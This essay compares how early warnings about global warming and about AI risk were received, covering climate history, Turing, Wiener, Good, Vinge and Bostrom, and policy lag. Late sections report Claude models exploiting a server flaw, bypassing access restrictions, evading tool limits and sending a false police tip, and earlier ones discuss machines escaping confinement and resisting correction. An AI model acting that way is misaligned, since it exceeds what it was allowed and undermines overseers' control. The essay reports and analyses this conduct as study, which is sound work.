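# How early climate warnings and early AI risk warnings were received

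## The two sets of warnings and how a delay is measured

Specialists described the dangers of global warming and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) long before anyone could measure the damage. A century passed between the first calculation of global warming and the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, and much of the predicted warming occurred in that time. Warnings about AI date from the mid-twentieth century, but they drew little notice outside a small circle until the 2020s and have only recently led to legislation. Whether the response to AI is repeating the long climate delay depends partly on facts about AI that nobody yet knows. It also depends on how one measures a delay and how much the reception of one warning can teach us about another.

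### What the scientists warned of

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide in the air absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down, so with more of the gas, the surface has to get warmer before the planet loses as much energy as it receives. People add carbon dioxide mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Oceans and plants take up roughly half, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The gas therefore accumulates, and cutting yearly emissions slows the warming but doesn't reverse it. Scientists express the strength of the effect as climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* reports continuing disagreement over the speed and amount of change, but not over whether it is happening.

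The AI warning concerns systems more capable than the people who build them. Developers train such systems to pursue aims, but they cannot reliably check which aims a system has ended up with. A system that plans better than its overseers, and whose aims differ from theirs, has a reason to prevent correction, because correction would stop it from achieving those aims. This requires no malice. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, compares such a system to people who build a house on an ants' nest and feel nothing towards the ants. In Clarke and Eddy's 2017 account, a machine that can improve its own program might very quickly exceed human understanding, and safeguards would then come too late. Catastrophe could also come from the people who use AI, since a system that obeys its users perfectly could still give many of them the ability to make a biological weapon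 or attack a power grid.

"AI risk" covers both loss of control and large-scale misuse. It excludes lost jobs, biased decisions and other harms that deserve their own names. Extinction risk is the part of AI risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and the estimates that make headlines usually refer to it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Figures like this are personal judgements and aren't based on measurements, unlike the carbon dioxide record, which comes from decades of air samples.

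### Counting the years

A policy lag is the number of years between a stated warning event and a stated policy event. Both ends need naming. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a pair of reports on hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol, started each case from the "first plausible early warning", as slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) show, and then asked what societies did with the knowledge. That start gives nearly the longest count available, and "plausible" is a word that hindsight makes easier to apply. Five milestones give a fuller picture:

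- **First technical warning:** a specialist publishes reasoning or a calculation that links the cause to the danger.
- **First official study:** a government, or a body that advises one, examines the danger.
- **Jump in salience:** the attention that the public, press and politicians pay to the issue rises abruptly.
- **First binding rule:** a law or treaty creates an obligation that somebody can enforce, as opposed to a voluntary promise.
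- **First measurable effect on the cause:** emissions fall, or developers hold back dangerous systems, because of the policy.

The last of these is much harder to observe for AI. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that global warming is objectively measurable, while AI capabilities, and especially AI risks, are not. Success in AI safety may look like one more year in which nothing terrible happened.

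The length of the climate delay depends heavily on the starting date. Here the delay ends with the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding national limits on emissions, which governments adopted in 1997 and which took effect in 2005.

| Start of the count | Year | Years to adoption (1997) | Years to legal force (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First technical calculation | 1896 | 101 | 109 |
| Official study, as part of a wider report | 1965 | 32 | 40 |
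| Official study devoted to carbon dioxide | 1979 | 18 | 26 |
| Jump in salience | 1988 | 9 | 17 |

Even a single row is open to argument. Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who made the 1896 calculation, thought a warmer world would be pleasant, so a strict reader would date the first technical *warning* later. Writers who compare climate with AI also disagree about the starting date. Second Thoughts dates the first recognition of a serious problem to the 1950s; MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) dates it to the early 1970s; and Richard Clarke, in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, counts a 1981 paper by the NASA scientist James Hansen among the first alarms. The end point is equally debatable, since Finland taxed carbon in 1990, only two years after the jump in salience.

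The range of possible delays is similar for AI. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing spoke of machines taking control, public attention jumped in 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The delay before the Act is therefore 73 years if counted from Turing's remarks, or one year if counted from the jump in public attention.

### Who has made the comparison, and for what

The earliest systematic attempt came from people who wanted to forecast how governments would behave. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled past events resembling the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. They chose six features that a useful precedent should share with AGI: the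 threat's timing is hard to predict, the world has little experience of it, the stakes are global, a good outcome requires both global coordination and careful work in advance, and policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.

Climate did badly on this test, chiefly because its expected damage looked far smaller and fell more on poor people in poor countries than on the officials deciding what to do. Muehlhauser and Sinick found the 2008 financial crisis more instructive because it hurt many powerful people, who still failed to foresee it or coordinate against it. MIRI presented all this as the product of shallow investigation. The verdict on climate also concerns a narrow question, whether officials act sensibly when their own lives are at stake. The climate record is unusually long and well documented on a different question, how institutions treat a theoretical warning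 before the harm appears.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) suggests that early action is rare. It looked into 20 possible attempts to head off a severe problem a decade or more in advance, without broad scientific concern or experience of similar problems. In ten to twenty hours of work it found no clear example, though six cases might qualify on closer study. The best known case remained that of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret.

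*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), by the former White House security officials Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, profiles experts whose alarms went unheeded. The book calls them Cassandras, after the Trojan princess cursed to foresee the future and never be believed. Its subjects include Hansen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five years away or sixty, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act. Clarke and Eddy wanted a National Warning Office in the White House to look for such experts.

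Their tool is the "Cassandra Coefficient", which Clarke explained in an interview with Big Think. It sorts the evidence under four headings:

- **The warner** should be a recognised expert who works from data, feels personally responsible for raising the alarm and has typically never predicted a disaster before.
- **The decision makers** are likely to miss a warning if nobody clearly owns the problem, if it upsets their existing agenda, or if they cannot follow the science.
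- **The issue** itself invites neglect when it is complex, enormous or without precedent.
- **The critics** matter for how they object. Clarke said that Hansen's critics, pressed on his forecast of rapid sea-level rise, never called his data wrong; they complained that he had leapt beyond the scientific method.

The coefficient has 24 factors. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of the book, notes that Clarke and Eddy leave the weighing of these factors to an analyst's subjective judgement. Hansen closely fits their description of a warner. Yudkowsky fits it less well, because his case in 2017 was an argument about machines that did not exist, with no data series to support it.

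A sceptical reviewer, the investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor (2018), applied the method to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which were correct, and concluded that it would have given them somewhat low priority. Other warnings produced only a "firm 'maybe'". He also found an error in the AI chapter, where Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert in the field expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years. By his account, fewer than half did. The coefficient seems useful as a checklist of reasons why officials ignore people, but it has not been shown to identify the people who are right.

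By 2025 and 2026, people were using the comparison mostly to persuade. Chatonsky wanted an intergovernmental panel for AI modelled on the climate one. The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, accused liberals, journalists and academics of treating AI the way the right treated climate change. Congdon (2025), in *An Inconvenient Truth*, thought that nothing about AI risk had yet had the reach of Al Gore's 2006 film. A climate campaigner, in *Notes from the other existential risk*, offered AI safety advocates five lessons from the climate movement's mistakes, including that facts and fear persuade fewer people than campaigners hope and that a crisis rarely brings change by itself.

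Opponents use the same parallel to argue against AI warnings. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* presents AI risk as the latest product of people whose climate deadlines have passed. Its main example is Bill McKibben, who wrote an early popular book on warming and later signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. McKibben had cited the neglected climate warnings as a reason to "actually think this one through" with AI. Both sides point to the fact that he warned about both risks, but they disagree about whether his climate warning was sound.

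### Remembered warnings and forgotten ones

All of these arguments have a selection problem. If officials ignore a thousand warnings and thirty come true, inquiries and memoirs will cover those thirty and leave out the other 970. Their readers will see thirty ignored experts who were all right, even though only 3 percent of the ignored warnings came true. One famous case such as Hansen's can show that officials sometimes ignore a correct warning, but not that ignored warnings are usually correct.

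*Warnings* has this weakness. As Warwick describes the book, its first part covers eight predictions that people ignored and its second part covers seven current ones, so the template for judging open cases comes largely from cases already known to have ended badly. Bayesian Investor observes that thousands of competent people are warning about one company or another at any given time, and that he ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their wrong ones. Warnings that people heed can also vanish from the record, because if the repair works, the predicted harm doesn't occur and the warning looks foolish afterwards.

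Collecting failures instead produces the opposite bias. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists the AI warnings alongside twentieth-century prophecies, including the scholar Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. The list shows that eminent people can be confidently wrong about catastrophe. But if a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so such a list can only include extinction warnings that failed or are still open.

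The question requires a count that does not start from the outcome, and the closest is in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, an environmental researcher, not the NASA scientist.) They searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They confirmed a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they set at 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. For that evidence they looked first to international scientific panels, then to national agencies, and to individual journal articles only where neither had reported.

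| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

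Global warming is on the list. Two mid-1990s books had treated it as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk.

The four confirmed cases were not harmless. In 1976 President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole American population after a new flu strain infected soldiers at one army base. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was unreasonable given what was known at the time.

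Their result is good evidence against the common belief that most alleged cases of over-regulation turn out to be false alarms. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, who had good reason to pick strong examples. Hansen and Tickner concede that their sorting of the cases is open to dispute. For instance, they count monosodium glutamate in food as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. The 32 unsettled cases matter more, because some of them may eventually be added to the four confirmed false alarms. Proving that something does no harm is difficult, so a demanding standard of proof keeps that number low.

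For climate and AI, the larger limit is the definition of a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner were counting regulatory errors, so they did not count mistaken warnings that officials ignored. This excludes the coffee scare, along with every mistaken warning too obscure to appear in a critic's book. Their figures therefore cannot be used to calculate how often ignored warnings come true.

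## The first warnings, issued before any observed harm

The first people to hear warnings about global warming or AI risk did not know how often such warnings turned out to be right, so they had to judge the arguments themselves. Climate scientists tested much of their reasoning in laboratories and in the open air before the warming became visible, while early AI theorists had far less to test.

### A warming that its discoverers welcomed

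Arrhenius was mainly interested in the ice ages. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), he balanced the heat that each band of latitude received against the heat it lost, allowing for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 5 °C. The estimate was crude but, according to History of Information's *Arrhenius First Quantifies the Impact of Carbon Dioxide on the Greenhouse Effect*, not greatly different from later ones.

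Other scientists dismissed the idea as faulty, as the American Institute of Physics recounts in *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). A laboratory result seemed to support them. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported a test in which an assistant sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. Removing a third of the gas barely changed how much radiation got through, so Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all it could. This did not rule out warming, because heat escapes to space from high, thin air, where absorption is far from complete. Extra gas raises the level from which heat can escape. The air there is colder and radiates less, so everything below warms until the heat leaving the planet again matches the sunlight it absorbs. Many scientists also expected the oceans to absorb whatever carbon dioxide people emitted.

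Guy Stewart Callendar reopened the question in 1938. He worked on steam engines and turbines for a living, and according to Nautilus he began his paper by predicting that few scientists would accept human influence on something so vast. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, Callendar (1938) estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003 °C a year. Records from 200 weather stations showed slightly faster warming. Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist in his audience, called the match "rather a coincidence".

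Simpson's criticism had some merit. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, found Callendar's carbon dioxide figures very close to those scientists have since measured in air trapped in ice. But they also report that human influence on temperature did not rise above natural variability until the 1970s, so Callendar was wrong to see that influence in the warming before 1938. His critics focused on this weak evidence, though the theory itself was sound.

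Neither Arrhenius nor Callendar was alarmed by the prospect of warming. Arrhenius expected carbon dioxide to take about a thousand years to double. Callendar projected a similarly slow rise because he assumed emissions would continue at a constant rate, but they grew exponentially. Most scientists who considered the matter were also unconcerned. Scientific American's *The Discovery of Global Warming* sums up their view as being that if the warming continued for a few centuries, so much the better.

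### Finding the gas in the air

Cold War funding for weather and ocean research led to better answers. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, used radioactive carbon to estimate how quickly the sea absorbs carbon dioxide. They concluded that a typical molecule stays in the air for about ten years, which sounded reassuring. Callendar had assumed that the deep ocean takes thousands of years to turn over, and Archer and Pierrehumbert think he understood this point better than Revelle and Suess did. But Revelle also saw that seawater chemistry limits how much of the gas the sea can absorb, so a 10 percent rise in the air adds only about 1 percent to the carbon dissolved at the surface. Revelle and Suess called the burning of fossil fuels a large-scale geophysical experiment, though they were more curious than alarmed about it.

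The following year Charles David Keeling, also at Scripps, began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from factories and forests. He found about 315 parts per million (ppm), a level that fell each year as northern plants grew and rose as they decayed. By 1960 he could show that the level was also climbing from year to year, so the oceans were not absorbing all the carbon dioxide people emitted.

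In 1965, seven decades after Arrhenius, an official body finally described warming as a possible danger. A panel under Revelle, writing in an appendix to a pollution report by President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers, expected carbon dioxide to rise by about a quarter by 2000 and thought the resulting changes in climate could harm people. For perhaps $500 million a year, the panel suggested, reflective particles could be scattered over large areas of ocean so that the Earth would absorb less sunlight, but it did not propose burning less fuel.

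Two years later Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory, published the first convincing calculation for the whole depth of the atmosphere. They treated the air as a single column of many layers. A computer worked out how much radiation each layer absorbed and gave off, moved heat upwards wherever the air became unstable, and repeated the calculation until the column lost as much energy as it gained. With the amount of water vapour fixed, doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 1.3 °C. When they let water vapour increase with temperature, as it does in real air, the surface warmed by about 2.3 °C. The upper atmosphere cooled as the surface warmed, which later helped scientists rule out a brighter sun as the cause, since that would have warmed the air at every height.

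### The forcing calculation

The physical argument reduces to two steps. Forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the planet keeps before it has warmed in response. For carbon dioxide a good approximation, which Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998, is:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The relationship is logarithmic because carbon dioxide already blocks the middle of its absorption band, the near-saturation that misled Ångström. Extra gas therefore absorbs mainly at the edges, and each doubling adds the same forcing of 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre.

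The second step multiplies the forcing by a sensitivity parameter, the degrees of eventual warming per watt. If only temperature changed, the parameter would be about 0.3, and doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.1 °C of warming. Water vapour, melting snow and changing clouds raise the parameter to about 0.8 on modern central estimates, which gives 3 °C. Arrhenius's estimate of 5 °C corresponds to a parameter of about 1.35.

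Weart (2007), in *The History of Climate Change Science*, puts the level in the early nineteenth century at about 290 ppm. Starting from there, and counting carbon dioxide alone:

| Carbon dioxide | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming at 0.3 | Eventual warming at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 ppm (1958) | 0.44 | 0.1 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 330 ppm (mid-1970s) | 0.69 | 0.2 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 580 ppm (a doubling) | 3.7 | 1.1 °C | 3.0 °C |

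The first two rows show why the warning came so long before the evidence. Global temperature naturally varies by a tenth or two of a degree from year to year, and the oceans delay the full warming by decades. Even in the mid-1970s, a careful observer with good thermometers would have struggled to distinguish human-caused warming from natural variation.

Before any harm was observed, scientists had already checked most of the steps linking fossil fuels to warming. Around 1860, John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Keeling later showed that the gas was accumulating in the air. Suess found that carbon from fossil fuels, which is too old to contain any radioactive carbon, was diluting the radioactive carbon in the air and in recent wood, so the source was not in serious doubt. The effect of clouds, future emissions and the damage from a given amount of warming remained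 uncertain. But every plausible estimate of the warming from added carbon dioxide was above zero, so even a sceptic who rejected Arrhenius's 5 °C had to accept some warming.

### The wrong purpose in a fast machine

Turing's warnings of 1951 were asides in talks on whether machines could think. His remark about machines taking control came in a Manchester lecture, where he argued that they would soon outstrip people. He was milder on BBC radio that year. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would feel greatly humbled. Turing thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Like Arrhenius, he did not consider the matter urgent or call for any action.

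Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, asked people to change course. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described a checkers-playing machine at IBM that adjusted its strategy based on the games it had played. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a designer could lose track of how a machine reached its decisions. Speed made this worse, because even if people eventually understood the machine, they might be too late to stop it.

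Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared such machines to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a man's wish for £200 by having his son killed at work, so the money comes as compensation. If people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

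Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody has put in. Any intentions it seems to have, in his view, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

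Samuel's point that machines have no will is a fair answer to the fear of a machine with ambitions. It does little against the bottle factory, which has no will either and does exactly what its owner specified. Wiener had located the trouble in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", since a machine can correctly derive a disastrous step from a badly stated goal. Samuel never changed his position, and his two later criticisms of Wiener were reasonable in 1981, when he made them. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also faulted Wiener for having thought too little of computers in 1952, when Wiener expected them to stay far simpler than the brain.

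The press did cover Wiener's warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper headline of the time, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness. But journalists already associated the subject with familiar fiction. Burck (1964), in the Fortune feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines.

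The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, added the argument that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine before 2000. He believed it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. Good welcomed the machine whose danger he described, much as Arrhenius had looked forward to a warmer world. In a private note from 1998, he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead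 of "survival".

At a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) warned that superhuman intelligence could cause human extinction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought attempts to confine it would fail. A person locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly, he argued, would eventually give them helpful advice that also allowed the prisoner to escape. He did not expect bans to work either, because anyone who obeyed one would lose to those who did not. He said he would be proved wrong if computer hardware levelled off in the early 2000s because people could no longer manage the complexity of designing it.

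The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these scattered arguments into a book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any aim. He extended the point about resisting correction, arguing that most aims also give a system reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. A system might therefore behave well while it was weak and stop doing so once nobody could correct it.

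The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, in an interview that February (Robohub, *The case against killer robots*, 2015). He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He thought both might matter in hundreds of years, but he could not see how to work productively on either now. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison and said he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

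### Premises that nobody could test

Laid out in order, the argument that Bostrom inherited and extended has five premises. Their standing in 2015 was very uneven.

| Premise | What people could check by 2015 |
|---|---|
| Machines can surpass people at most kinds of thinking | In part: programs beat the champions at checkers and chess, but each could do only one thing |
| Machines that design machines can improve very quickly | No: AI research was still almost entirely human work |
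| A machine will follow the aim it has, even where its makers meant something else | Yes, in small programs |
| A capable machine with the wrong aim will resist correction | No: no program understood that it had overseers |
| People will fail to contain such a machine | No |

The third, Wiener's, had the best support. In 1994, the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and some grew tall and fell over, which counted as moving fast. Nobody had a comparable example for the fourth, which was a deduction about systems that did not exist. Even if the deduction was valid, it might not show how real systems would turn out.

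The structure of the argument also differs from the climate case. The main uncertainty about climate was how much warming to expect, whereas the AI warnings depend on several premises all being true. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday scenarios require a long series of conditions, and that the catastrophe doesn't happen if any one of them fails. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), which quotes him, gives the usual answer that a dangerous machine could arise in many ways, so ruling out one leaves the others. Someone might also build one on purpose. This answer has some force against a sceptic who attacks a single scenario, but less against one who doubts the first premise, which nearly all the scenarios share.

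### Which dismissals were reasonable

In both cases, the most common reason for dismissing the warnings was that the danger was too distant. Arrhenius's estimate of a thousand years assumed the coal consumption of the 1890s. Ng pointed out that translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so humans must learn in a very different way. This was a good reason to doubt that the programs of 2015 were close to human thought, but it didn't support his estimate of hundreds of years. Like Callendar, he was projecting from a rate of progress that was about to change.

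Ng also put too much weight on the machines being far off. Yampolskiy points out that safety methods might take even longer to develop than the machines, in which case having decades left would not justify waiting. Ng's Mars comparison works only for a problem that grows slowly and visibly enough for people to deal with it when it arrives. If Wiener was right about speed, AI is not that kind of problem. The real disagreement was about whether it is, which Ng's joke about Mars did not address.

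Still, those who called the early AI dates premature were right for a long time. Good's deadline of 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Computers could barely play chess when he made the forecast in 1965, so a government that reorganised its research around it then would have been guarding against a danger at least 35 years away.

The charge of speculation had more merit. It was fair against Callendar's temperature record in 1938. By 1967, after Keeling's measurements and Manabe and Wetherald's model had been published, it still applied to estimates of the amount of warming and the damage, but no longer to the basic claim. For AI risk, the charge remained fair through 2015 against claims about runaway AI and extinction. Yampolskiy generally likens AI risk scepticism to climate denial, but he accepts that "scepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent systems,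 because such systems do not exist and nobody can test them. The charge was weak against Wiener's narrower point about badly stated purposes, which anyone with a computer could have investigated in 1960, though hardly anyone did.

Some critics objected to the credentials of the people giving the warnings. Callendar was a steam engineer, an outsider to climatology. Before the Second World War, climatologists largely compiled averages, and their textbooks held that people affect climate only locally and briefly. Splinter likewise described Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both warned of AI, as people without close knowledge of the technology. Yampolskiy makes a similar objection to AI researchers, most of whom, he says, have never studied AI safety. He compares them to experts on cement, who aren't necessarily experts on where to put emergency exits. In both cases, credentials were the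 weakest grounds for dismissing the warnings. Wiener and Turing had helped to found the field whose researchers ignored them, and a meteorologist could have checked Callendar's carbon dioxide figures regardless of Callendar's profession.

### The comparison with prophecy

Some critics go beyond calling AI warnings speculative and say they belong with religious prophecy. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books on robotics with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Both promised a new world and perfected bodies, but in the robotics books evolution replaced God and the new bodies were machines. Geraci was describing hopes of salvation more than fears of extinction, but critics have extended the comparison to those fears.

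Skeptics of AI risk argue that everyone who has named a date for the end of the world has been wrong so far, so anyone who predicts it again must explain why this time is different. In their view, climate scientists can do so because they have long series of data and published models whose projections have mostly come true, and because they describe a process already under way. AI theorists have no comparable data, expect a sudden break with the past, and work in a field that has often promised too much. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that most AI researchers were disappointed with the results of the previous 25 years.

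Defenders of the early AI risk warnings reply that Joseph Fourier described the greenhouse effect in the 1820s, long before temperatures rose, and people don't dismiss his work as prophecy. Similarly, Einstein predicted gravitational waves from theory in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015.

The reply refutes the claim that a warning without data is only prophecy, because Callendar had no record of successful forecasts in 1938 either. It is less convincing as a comparison of evidence. Fourier was explaining heat that anyone could measure, and physicists could work out from Einstein's equations what to look for, but Bostrom gave his readers no such guidance. AI researchers' broken promises show that they are poor judges of dates, which is a reason to doubt Good's and Vinge's timetables but has no bearing on what a superhuman machine would do. The resemblance to religion might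 explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it isn't evidence for or against the idea.

### When the harm began to show

According to Archer and Pierrehumbert, human-caused warming emerged from natural variation in the 1970s, about eighty years after Arrhenius's calculation. Agreement took longer. The Charney report of 1979 still relied on physics and models, James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that he had detected the warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) cautiously recognised a human influence in 1995. Higher temperatures were not yet damage, but from then on the dispute was about something people could observe.

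The nearest candidate for AI is very recent. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude during tests and internal work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reported that in one case a Claude model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, stating that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

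Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than incidents it had disclosed in July and September, in which models took offensive action against outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers altered a transcript from one of those incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway. But Anthropic found that the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

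These incidents are small examples of the kind of failure Wiener described. Machines pursued an assigned task by means their makers did not want, in places where the makers were not watching closely enough. The incidents support the third premise with evidence from real systems rather than toy ones. They do not support the fourth, since no model in Anthropic's account resisted correction or sought power for itself. Outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's own reports. A false tip to the police is a slight harm with a clear cause, but it is not a catastrophe or visibly the start of one. The incidents are closer to Keeling's first readings than to the warming of the 1970s, but Keeling's readings came with a formula for predicting what would follow.

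## The first official studies: climate 1979 to 1985, AI 2009 to 2022

The first climate panels could use physics to give governments a numerical estimate of the danger, with a margin of error. The AI panels that met three decades later had only their members' judgement to rely on. Both broadly advised funding research and holding off on restrictions.

### The Charney report and its reception

Carbon dioxide reached Washington's agenda through an argument about energy. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter wanted to spend $88 billion on turning coal and shale into liquid fuels that would emit more carbon dioxide than the fuels already in use. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald attacked the idea in the Washington Post. Senator Abraham Ribicoff noticed his article and asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, for guidance. *Early Climate Change Consensus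 at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel 2010) tells this history from committee minutes and letters. The Academy itself recorded that the White House science office had asked for an independent check on earlier studies.

Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and eight colleagues examined only how well the warming could be estimated. They put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. They looked for an overlooked effect that might make the warming negligible and found none, but they thought the oceans could delay it by several decades. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, warned that a government that waited to see what happened might wait too long.

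In October 1979, members of Suomi's own board complained of the report's "hurried and irregular procedures" and disliked seeing outsiders treat its findings as the board's official position. The following spring, when the Council on Environmental Quality drafted a report that expressed more concern, Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, replied angrily that it was a disservice to alarm the public about hazards so "speculative and uncertain". A second Academy group, under the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling, expected carbon dioxide to pose very divisive questions for every country but saw no need to hurry, writing, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

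In June 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which set a target of 2 million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992 and ordered the Academy to study the effects of the resulting carbon dioxide.

### Two reports in one week

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published first, releasing *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* on 18 October 1983. The policy analyst Stephen Seidel and the consultant Dale Keyes tested whether taxes or bans on fossil fuels could slow the warming. Only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 made much difference, cutting the warming expected by 2100 from 5 °C to 3.5 °C. They judged such a ban economically and politically infeasible, and recommended more research on how to adapt.

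The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* called the report the government's first warning of serious consequences, although President Johnson's advisers had given one in 1965. Seidel told Gizmodo that a senior EPA official had passed the report to the New York Times, which put it on the front page, and that the agency held a press conference the same day. Time's *Government studies warn of dramatic changes in climate* quoted some of the headlines that followed, including "Warming Spells Disaster".

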